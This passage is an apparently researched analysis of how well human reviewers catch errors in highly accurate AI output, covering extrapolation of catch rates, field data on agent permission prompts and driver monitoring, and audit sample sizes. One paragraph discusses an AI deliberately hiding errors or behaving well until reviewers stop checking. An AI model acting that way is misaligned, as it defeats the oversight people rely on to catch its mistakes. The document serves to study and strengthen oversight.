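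Above 99 percent, a decline in accuracy is much harder to distinguish from chance. If an AI's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, its errors become ten times as common, yet a run of 100 outputs will often still contain none. A decline that small matters little in Lijo's example, where a reviewer who has stopped checking loses about four seconds per draft. A decline to 90 percent would lose the reviewer 42 minutes per draft, but it would also produce about ten errors in 100 outputs, which anyone checking would notice quickly. An organization could therefore leave most outputs unchecked and still detect a serious decline if it keeps checking a random sample.

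### Who pays, and for which errors

The model minimises the total time lost by everyone, but Lijo notes that the loss from an escaped error often falls on someone other than the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes. The reviewer's personal break-even error rate is then 5/50, or 10 percent. With an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time, this reviewer would not check at all, and 1,000 errors would escape in 10,000 drafts instead of 85. Checking less can therefore be rational for the reviewer but a mistake for the customer. Observing that people check less as an AI improves does not show whether they are weighing their own loss or the total.

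Using a single average for the harm an error does also hides severe errors. If an AI that writes prescriptions is 99.9 percent accurate and one in ten of its errors is a dangerous dose, then one prescription in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who can reliably check the dose in half a minute would spend about 83 hours for each dangerous dose caught, and preventing harm to a patient is surely worth more than that. Reading the rest of the prescription may still not be worthwhile. With a very accurate AI, it may be better to check fewer things than to check everything less carefully.

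The model also assumes that the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average loss. A hospital might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, just as people buy insurance.

The model works poorly for deliberately hidden errors. If an attacker or the AI itself conceals errors so that finding one takes 50 minutes on average instead of 5, the break-even rate rises from 0.85 to 8.5 percent. Under the formula, reviewers should then check less, because each minute of checking finds fewer errors, unless the hidden errors are also much more harmful. They may well be, since whoever hides an error presumably wants it to do damage. The model also leaves out deterrence. Someone who knows that reviewers stop checking after a long clean record can behave well until the checking stops, and the past error rate then predicts little about the next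 output.

An AI's accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose it is 99.9 percent accurate on nine in ten drafts and 90 percent accurate on the rest, which are more difficult. Its overall accuracy is then about 98.9 percent. A reviewer who knows only the overall figure should check every draft for 1.3 minutes, and would let through 85 of the 109 errors in 10,000 drafts. A reviewer who can recognise the difficult drafts should check those for 12.3 minutes each and skip the others, which takes slightly less time and lets through about 17 errors.

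Identifying the difficult drafts is the hard part. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* tested an obvious method, showing people how confident the system is in each answer, and found that it did not help them use an aid more accurately. Explanations helped in that study, but they helped only partly in an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which 193 people chose vehicles for 120 missions with advice that was 65 or 90 percent reliable. Some of them also saw how the system had calculated its scores. The extra detail stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable system, but it did not make them less likely to accept bad advice from the more reliable one.

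Gegoff and colleagues point out that an explanation can expose an error only if people still do some checking. Organizations could avoid relying on reviewers' judgment by auditing samples of each type of document and assigning more checking time to the types the AI gets wrong. This would not help with errors spread evenly across types, or with a new kind of document that no one has audited.

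## Can a trend measured below 95 percent accuracy be extended past 99 percent?

An organization that has people review the output of a 99.9 percent accurate AI wants to know what share of the AI's errors they will catch. Most existing measurements come from aids that were wrong at least 5 percent of the time, so the obvious method is to extend the trend. As an invented example, suppose reviewers caught 80 percent of errors when an aid was wrong on 20 percent of items, and 70 percent when it was wrong on 5 percent. The forecast for a much lower error rate depends mostly on which curve is drawn through those two points.

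| Curve | Catch rate at 0.1% errors | Catch rate at 0.01% errors | Errors escaped in 10,000 outputs at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the error rate | 67% | 67% | 3 |
| Straight line in the logarithm of the error rate | 42% | 25% | 6 |
| Logistic curve in the logarithm of the error rate | 34% | 17% | 7 |
| Checker who stops below a break-even error rate | 0% | 0% | 10 |

On the straight line, the catch rate falls by the same amount for every point taken off the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 20 to 5 percent lowered the catch rate by 10 points. Cutting it from 5 to 0.1 percent would lower the catch rate by only about 3 more.

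On the logarithmic line, the ratio between error rates matters instead. Going from 20 to 5 percent is a fourfold drop, while going from 5 to 0.1 percent is a fiftyfold drop, or almost three more fourfold drops. Each fourfold drop lowers the catch rate by another 10 points. The line gives a negative catch rate at error rates below about three in a million. The logistic curve avoids this by using odds. The odds of catching an error are 4 to 1 at the higher error rate and 7 to 3 at the lower one, and each further fourfold drop shrinks them by the same proportion.

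Extrapolation also magnifies small inaccuracies in the measurements. If the true catch rate at a 5 percent error rate were 65 percent instead of 70, the logarithmic forecast for a 0.1 percent error rate would be 23 percent instead of 42. If the true catch rate were 75 percent, the forecast would be 61 percent.

The disagreement between the curves matters less for the number of escaped errors, which ranges only from 3 to 10.

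### Which curve fits the earlier findings?

Foroughi and colleagues' results support extending the trend in a straight line, since their participants detected failures about equally well on displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. So does the attention model of Wickens and colleagues, in which the catch rate levels off because people look at some places even when they expect nothing to happen there. Schuler's meta-analysis also described the decline in checking as a straight line, with cross-checking falling nine points for every ten-point rise in reliability. At that rate, it would fall only about four points between 95 and 99.9 percent reliability. But a straight-line fit can't show whether the trend bends near 100 percent, because it produces a straight line either way.

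In the airport game studied by Mitroff and Biggs, players' catch rate fell by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in an item's frequency, which supports the logarithmic line. Signal detection theory instead supports something close to the logistic curve, because the ideal checker's catch rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the error rate.

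Two of the visual search experiments each measured detection at three levels of prevalence, so one can test extrapolation on a small scale by predicting the result at the lowest level from the other two.

| Experiment | Forecast for | Straight line | Logarithmic line | Logistic curve | Actual catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% prevalence, from 44% and 10% | 71% | 53% | 39% | 48% |
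| Fleck and Mitroff (no chance to correct answers) | 2% prevalence, from 50% and 10% | 79% | 72% | 67% | 69% |

The straight line overestimated the catch rate both times, by 23 and 10 points, and the actual rate fell between the other two curves. This is modest evidence, because the forecasts extended only ten and five times below the nearest measurement, and looking for an object in a picture differs from checking a claim. But Bailey and Scerbo's results with highly reliable cockpit displays are also hard to reconcile with a nearly flat line.

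The drop to zero comes from Lijo's model, in which checking is no longer worthwhile below a break-even error rate. The AI reviewer that Lijo tested tended to check everything or nothing. People who behaved this way could still produce a smooth curve as a group. If ten reviewers each stopped checking at a different error rate between 5 and 0.05 percent, their average catch rate would fall in small steps that look much like the logarithmic line, although no individual reviewer's catch rate would follow that line.

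### The errors that remain

None of the four curves accounts for differences in how hard the AI's errors are to catch. Suppose that when the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, four in five of its errors are obvious and the rest are subtle, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the obvious errors and 30 percent of the subtle ones. Overall they catch 70 percent, as in the example. If a more accurate AI makes only the subtle errors, equally vigilant reviewers will catch 30 percent of them, but if it makes only the obvious ones, they will catch 80 percent.

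Some of the errors that strong models still make are obvious to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the average for those five models fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

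The exam can't be used to estimate what share of an AI's remaining errors are this simple, because the researchers included only questions that were easy for people, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Wrong answers to easy questions can also be easy to overlook. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd, and people seldom look for such failures. A reviewer who could count the mugs may not bother if the AI has just solved something much harder.

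Because the AI is inconsistent, a reviewer who sees it answer one question correctly and then stops checking questions of that type relies on weaker evidence than it seems.

Other errors do seem to be harder for people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and its manual mode asks the user's permission before acting. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it, and partway through each session replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

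Anthropic ran its own automated checker on the same commands, and the checker let 116 of them through. Testers refused 6 of those 116 (5 percent), compared with 137 of the 937 that the checker blocked (15 percent), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. People were therefore worse at spotting the commands that the checker also missed. If a developer filters an AI's output through such a checker before anyone sees it, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, even if they are just as vigilant. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing human approval with the checker by default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly.

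Errors in long tasks may also be hard to see from the end result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A person who reads only the final answer will see neither the mistaken step nor the evidence against it. In 37 of 88 runs, the traced origin came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, though the two labels do not mean quite the same thing. The study did not measure how often people would have noticed the errors.

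### Expecting errors, and being able to stop looking

People in experiments usually have reason to expect errors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated AI agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Before starting, participants judged examples of actions that spent money, sent information, deleted something or opened private data. Those who were then asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the overreach.

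That is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. In Yan's study 39 percent of the actions were wrong, while each of Anthropic's testers faced one planted command in a whole session, so the difference is in the direction the trend predicts. But the people, tasks and kinds of error all differed, so drawing a curve through the two results would not be justified.

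Ordinary users probably expect errors less than either group did. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Users often reject a plan because they want something different, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. They do show that users who readily approve individual commands still pay attention to some things.

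Workers can also stop checking, which few experiments permit. An experiment that presents every item to the participant cannot record the failures that result. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts. If users caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in the other sessions, and dangerous commands were spread evenly across all sessions, the overall catch rate would be about 10 percent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

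Anthropic's testers had less at stake than real users because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so real users may have a higher catch rate.

### Months of exposure

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is as long as thirty of Sibley and colleagues' sessions. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, most of whom had used it for much longer than 20 hours. Several had used it for two or three years and for at least 90 percent of their driving.

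The best evidence about what happens over weeks also comes from driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers cars that could steer and control their speed but needed constant supervision. In an early trial, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. At the start, they were about as attentive with the system as without it, so an afternoon's experiment would have missed the problem.

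*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a later trial that followed 29 people driving a Volvo for four weeks. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its members were doing something else, such as eating or using a phone, more than 30 percent of the time throughout. Software updates and recruitment differed between the groups, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

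In the same article, 14 people new to such systems drove a Tesla for a month. The car reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and escalated its warnings if they did not respond. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how little they had to do to prevent escalation, and were looking away from the road more often around the alerts. Reviewers who must tick a box before approving an AI's draft might adapt in the same way, ticking every box but reading less.

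People also change how they check as they gain experience. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a summary of another Anthropic study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise found that those who watch an agent's output and step in when needed look less closely at its requests for approval. Someone who measured only how carefully people read approval requests would see a decline and miss the attention that had moved elsewhere. Whether watching and stepping in catches more errors than approving each step is unknown.

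### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability can change too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

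All 19 doctors were experienced, so their skill had presumably been stable beforehand. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. If loss of skill explains the whole difference, the loss is about a fifth. A loss of that size would lower a catch rate of 42 percent to about 33 percent, a drop roughly equal to the gap between the logarithmic line and the logistic curve.

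A Norwegian trial designed to look for the effect did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using the AI and in 27.2 percent after it was removed. The adjusted odds of finding one were 7 percent lower afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. That interval excludes a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but it overlaps the Polish interval, and the Norwegian team counted a slightly different kind of finding. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and after adjustment were no better or worse once it was removed.

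Training with AI may even improve doctors' unaided skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned with AI later did better without it, but the study had only six doctors. Overall, the colonoscopy evidence does not establish that using AI for a few months erodes skill, and there is little evidence about using it for several years.

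Evidence from aviation covers longer periods. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. Reviewing a contract or a diagnosis depends almost entirely on mental skills. Some regulators require regular practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Hardly any of the people who check AI output face a comparable rule.

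The same paper includes a model of an organization that chooses how much human skill to maintain. With its best automated checker, the organization detects 99.3 percent of errors, so it stops paying for practice. When the checker first fails, the staff detect only 21.5 percent. An organization with a worse checker keeps its staff in practice and detects 75 percent. These figures depend on the assumed costs, but they illustrate how a detection rate measured with a mediocre aid could overstate what the same staff would detect after years with an excellent one.

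### More outputs and less time for each

People tend to use a better AI for more work. If a reviewer works eight hours a day and their AI goes from producing 50 drafts a day to 500, the time available for each draft falls from almost ten minutes to about one. On the search curve from Lijo's model, in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, the catch rate drops from 85 to 17 percent. This calculation assumes the reviewer is as able and as suspicious as before, and it does not depend on the AI's error rate.

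Users who let an AI agent act without asking often do so because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The prompts also tend to show a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, found that people adjusted their oversight to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time pressure they were under. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what users want.

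In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. So could selection, because a tester who quickly approves everything reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads each command. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the commands.

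Adding staff does not always ease the load, because the new people may not be in the roles that are short of time. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by about 60 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of senior academics who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept grew by only 32 percent, so their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

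### Do drivers and users of AI agents give us a real catch rate?

Field records would answer much of this question if they showed what share of errors people caught, but records from driving and from AI agents usually include only the errors people caught or only the ones they missed.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 occasions on which 364 drivers took over from a driver-assistance system on real roads. The dataset includes only occasions when the driver acted, so it has no information about times when a driver should have acted and did not. Many of the takeovers were also not responses to errors. Wang and Zhou removed planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 events, and some of these happened because the driver disliked how closely the car was following.

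The collection is more informative about what happens once a driver notices. In 2,031 of the events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of those, the margin before a collision was smaller in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Noticing a failure does not immediately make the situation safe, so a driver can be counted as having caught an error and still crash.

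Crash rates under supervision depend on both how often the system errs and how often the driver corrects it, so a low rate could come from a reliable system with an inattentive driver or an unreliable system with an attentive one. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) also objects that Tesla's published figures for its supervised self-driving compare its cars with average driving, when the vehicles, drivers, roads and weather may all differ.

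Records of AI agents also don't show what share of the agents' errors users catch. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 permission prompts are dangerous. Since users approve 97 percent, they reject about 300, and those 300 may include all ten dangerous prompts or none of them. The 290 reports of damaged files omit the deletions that users prevented, because nobody reports those. To measure how many errors users catch, someone would have to review what the agent did and determine which actions were wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20 percent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

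Anthropic's planted-command experiment comes closest to measuring a real catch rate, because the company knew exactly how many dangerous commands people saw. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6 percent figure is also precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 16 percent. But it comes from hired testers facing an artificial error, not from people doing their ordinary work. Even for a tester who had already seen 50 harmless prompts, one dangerous command in 51 is an error rate of 2 percent. The figure therefore applies to people supervising an AI that is about 98 percent accurate, and estimating the catch rate at 99.9 percent would still require extrapolation.

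### What can be carried over

The tendency to check less as a system becomes more reliable probably extends fairly well past 99 percent accuracy. Laboratory participants check a reliable aid less than an unreliable one, drivers watch the road less after a month with a system that works, and users of AI agents approve almost everything or stop being asked. It is less certain that people will catch a smaller share of errors, because that also depends on which errors remain. If a new model's mistakes were mostly easy to spot, reviewers who checked less could still catch a larger share than before.

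The mechanisms also carry over. Low expectation of failure, the effort of checking, competing work and growing trust all affected people in experiments, and each has a recognisable counterpart in the field. For example, checking a setup script takes effort because the user has to open it, and hundreds of prompts in a session are competing work. Knowing the mechanism is often enough to improve a design. A prompt that showed which files a command would delete should help at any error rate, even if nobody can predict by how much.

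The size of the effect does not carry over to AI that is more than 99 percent accurate. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. These factors are distinct from the error rate, and all of them can change when an organization replaces one AI with a better one. A catch rate of 70 percent describes how well particular people caught particular errors in the time they had.

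Whether an organization needs to forecast its reviewers' catch rate depends on how many errors it can tolerate. An AI that is 99.9 percent accurate makes about ten errors in 10,000 outputs. An organization that can tolerate all ten needs no forecast, because it would meet its target with no checking. One that can tolerate only five needs reviewers who catch at least half. In the invented example, only the straight line predicts a catch rate that high, and it did worst in both tests against real data. Such an organization would have to measure its reviewers' catch rate at the error rate they will face.

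## How many outputs must be reviewed to measure a catch rate for rare errors?

An organization can measure its reviewers' catch rate only when the AI makes mistakes, because approving a correct output doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught a wrong one. The precision of the measurement therefore depends on how many errors the sample contains. The number of outputs needed is the number of errors needed divided by the error rate.

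Suppose the true catch rate is about 50 percent and the organization wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula for estimating a share gives

errors needed = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

The table shows how many outputs are needed to include 96 errors on average, and how long one person would take to review them at 30 seconds each.

| AI accuracy | Outputs needed | Review time |
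|---|---|---|
| 90% | 960 | 8 hours |
| 99% | 9,600 | 80 hours |
| 99.9% | 96,000 | 800 hours |
| 99.99% | 960,000 | 8,000 hours |

For one full-time reviewer, 800 hours is 20 weeks and 8,000 hours is about four years.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test for an uncommon disease. They often use Buderer's formula, which divides the number of patients with the disease that a study needs by the disease's prevalence, as *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* explains. For a test that detects half of all cases of a disease with 10 percent prevalence, *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* lists 1,040 people for an interval 20 points wide. That is 104 cases instead of 96, probably because the paper calculates the interval more cautiously. An interval half as wide requires 4,020 people.

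The formula also shows that measuring how often reviewers catch errors takes far more outputs than measuring how often they leave correct outputs alone. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a laboratory test for respiratory infections, assumed that one person in ten would have a given infection. Estimating the share of infections detected to within 5 percentage points required 1,383 participants, while estimating the share of uninfected people correctly cleared required only 82. With the same assumptions about performance and an AI that is 99.9 percent accurate, an organization would need about 138,000 outputs to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch. It would need only 74, which they could review in under an hour, to roughly estimate the share of correct outputs they leave alone.

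Rare events can be scarce even in simulated data. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) tested scoring methods on artificial data with 100 events per run for most event rates, but only 20 for the rarest. At a rate of one in a million, 100 events would have required 100 million cases per run.

### Comparing two ways of reviewing

Organizations often want to know whether a change, such as a new interface, helps reviewers catch more errors. Suppose reviewers catch 50 percent of errors with the old interface and 60 percent with the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study needs about 388 errors with each interface. If the AI is 99.9 percent accurate, reviewers would have to check about 388,000 outputs with each interface, which would take almost 6,500 hours in total at 30 seconds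 per output.

Finding out whether review reduces errors at all can take far fewer outputs. Suppose 0.1 percent of outputs are wrong without review and 0.05 percent are wrong after it. Detecting this difference, again with an 80 percent chance, takes about 47,000 outputs with review and 47,000 without. Each batch is about an eighth of the size needed to compare catch rates of 50 and 60 percent, because the difference between 50 percent and zero is much larger.

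In such a study, the AI would make about 47 errors in the reviewed batch, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate only to within about 14 percentage points. The organization could be confident that review reduces errors and still not know whether its reviewers catch 36 or 64 percent of them.

Unlike the catch rate, the final error rate includes any mistakes that reviewers introduce, so an organization deciding whether to employ reviewers should measure the final error rate. The catch rate is more useful for comparing reviewers or predicting what would happen if the AI made more mistakes.

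Comparing the two interfaces by their final error rates, which would be 0.05 and 0.04 percent, would take about 706,000 outputs with each interface, instead of the 388,000 needed to compare catch rates. The AI makes more errors in some batches than in others by chance, so a low count of escaped errors may come from a good interface or from a batch with few AI errors. The catch rate avoids this problem because it accounts for how many errors the AI made, but only if someone has found them all.

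Aviation researchers have long worked with samples far smaller than these. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues warn in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that a simulator study with eight to ten pilots is often adequate for measuring routine performance but lacks the statistical power to show how pilots respond to abnormal events. If eight pilots each face one such event and four notice it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 16 to 84 percent. The same review examined 17 efforts to model pilot error and found that none had tested its predictions quantitatively, partly because errors are too rare to give a stable rate to test against.

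### Several errors seen by the same person

In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, 34 percent of 73 people noticed the automation's miss. With 73 independent observations, the confidence interval around that rate runs from roughly 24 to 46 percent, and halving its width would take about 290 people. If the true rates were 34 percent for this group and 50 percent for people supervising a less reliable system with the same miss, a study with 73 people in each group would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference.

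In a workplace, 73 errors might pass through the hands of five reviewers. Their results would not be independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch many errors and a careless one tends to miss many. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of errors each reviewer sees and ρ (rho) measures how strongly one person's results resemble each other. If everyone has the same chance of catching an error, ρ is 0. If some people catch every error and the rest catch none, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of errors by the design effect gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative.

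Suppose eight reviewers each see 12 errors, 96 in total, and ρ is 0.2. If the average catch rate is 50 percent, individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so it would be normal for one reviewer to catch 30 percent and another 70. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the 96 errors give only as much precision as 30 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to 18.

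Having the same eight people review more outputs would help only a little, because with ρ at 0.2, their results can never be more precise than results from 40 independent errors. The next table shows what it takes to match the precision of 96 independent errors when the AI is 99.9 percent accurate.

| Reviewers | Errors each must see | Outputs in total | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 96,000 | 8 |
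| 32 | 6 | 192,000 | 50 |
| 24 | 16 | 384,000 | 133 |
| 20 | 96 | 1,920,000 | 800 |
| 19 or fewer | Impossible | | |

The true value of ρ for people checking AI output is unknown, and single-failure experiments cannot measure it. The penalty applies only to conclusions about reviewers in general. A hospital that only wants to know how well its own eight reviewers perform does not have to allow for how those eight were chosen.

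Errors, like people, can be clustered. In *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on building and evaluating a medical dataset, many test items come from a small set of seed phrases. Items from the same seed are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. Likewise, if one misread column makes 20 figures wrong, they should count as closer to one error than to 20.

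All 73 participants faced the same miss, so the interval of 24 to 46 percent describes only how similar people would probably do on that miss. It does not account for differences between misses. To learn how well people detect misses in general, researchers would need many different misses as well as many people.

### What a flawless record proves

A record with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A clean record of *n* cases therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

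*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. None of the first 100 has a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3 percent. In robotics, where researchers often run only a few dozen trials, *Physical AI* (2026) reports that 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 13.9 percent, and 50 trials only those above 5.8 percent. The survey also notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, which would make these limits too low.

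*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, the result rules out only harm rates above about 0.57 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts without a harmful answer.

A model can also fail such a test even if its true failure rate is below the limit. At a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 prompts without a failure.

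Kaur also compares how much a clean result and a single failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.05 percent. After 520 clean answers, the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50 to about 44 percent. After 519 clean answers and one failure, it should rise to about 61 percent. Neither result is strong evidence, but the failure is more informative. If the two possible rates are instead 1 and 0.5 percent, the clean result is more informative, because a model with a 1 percent rate would probably have failed at least once.

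The same reasoning applies to reviewers, with the AI's errors as the cases and misses as the failures. An operator whose safety argument depends on a 99 percent catch rate needs its reviewers to catch 299 errors out of 299. At 99.9 percent accuracy, those errors are spread over about 299,000 outputs, which take almost 2,500 hours to review. If the reviewers miss one error, the operator needs a total of 473 errors, with all the others caught.

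Showing that a catch rate is merely high can be just as demanding if the true rate is close to the target. *KinyaMed* calculates that a system that recognises 95 percent of critical cases must be tested on 365 of them to have an 80 percent chance of showing that its rate is above 91 percent. The lower end of the confidence interval has to be above 91 percent, so an observed rate of exactly 91 percent is not enough.

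### Finding the errors that escaped

These calculations assume we know which outputs were wrong, but an error that reviewers missed looks like any other accepted output. Only an audit, an independent and more careful check, can find it.

Auditing only the outputs that reviewers flagged finds errors with few reviews, but it cannot measure the catch rate because it leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, and reviewers flag 100 outputs, of which 30 are real errors. The audit finds only those 30 errors, so the catch rate appears to be 100 percent. It is actually 30 percent, because the other 70 errors are among the 99,900 accepted outputs.

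No statistical method can determine the catch rate from flagged outputs alone. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any process that selects some items for attention and sets the rest aside. Suppose two companies have identical flagged outputs, but one company's accepted outputs are all correct and the other's are all wrong. An auditor who sees only the flagged outputs must give both companies the same answer. That answer avoids understating the second company's errors only if it allows for every accepted output being wrong.

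Auditing a sample of accepted outputs helps only if the auditor weights them properly. Suppose the auditor examines all 100 flagged outputs and a random 10,000 of the accepted ones, and finds 30 errors among the flagged outputs and seven among the accepted. Adding the two groups together gives 30 caught errors out of 37, a catch rate of 81 percent. But each accepted output in the sample represents about ten, so the seven errors represent about 70, and the best estimate of the catch rate is 30 percent.

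Medical researchers call the mistake partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Researchers often check every patient the algorithm flags but few or none of the others. Tang and colleagues recommend checking all the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the sample as in the example. In their simulations, this greatly reduced the bias.

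Weighting corrects the bias but does not add data. With only seven errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate in the example runs from about 17 to 52 percent. If a proper audit takes five minutes per output, producing this estimate takes the organization more than 800 hours.

Correcting for how cases were sampled can change a catch rate substantially. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that look for faults in tests of AI agents, and people checked a selection of the results. For ambiguous answer formats, people confirmed 20 faults, and a scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70 percent. But they had deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged cases than of the unflagged ones. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated catch rate was 25 percent, with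 an interval from 13 to 51 percent.

Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed faults, enough to estimate a 50 percent detection rate to within 10 percentage points, but they struggled to reach that number even after focusing on flagged cases. They had only ten confirmed examples of one kind of fault, and the interval for the same scanner's detection rate ran from 42 to 100 percent.

An organization that only wants to know that few errors escaped may not need the catch rate. If it audits 5,816 of 100,000 accepted outputs at random and finds no errors, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 50 of the 100,000 are wrong. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a limit on how far a better sampling method could reduce the number audited. Any audit that always passes an error-free batch, and has at most a 5 percent chance of passing one with 50 or more errors, must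 examine at least 1,900 outputs on average. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose each output, as long as the guarantee does not depend on assumptions about where the errors are.

An organization can turn a limit on escaped errors into a catch rate only if it also knows how many errors the AI made. Suppose the audit shows that no more than 49 errors escaped. If the AI made 100 errors, reviewers caught at least 51 percent. If it made 60, they may have caught as few as 11, or 18 percent.

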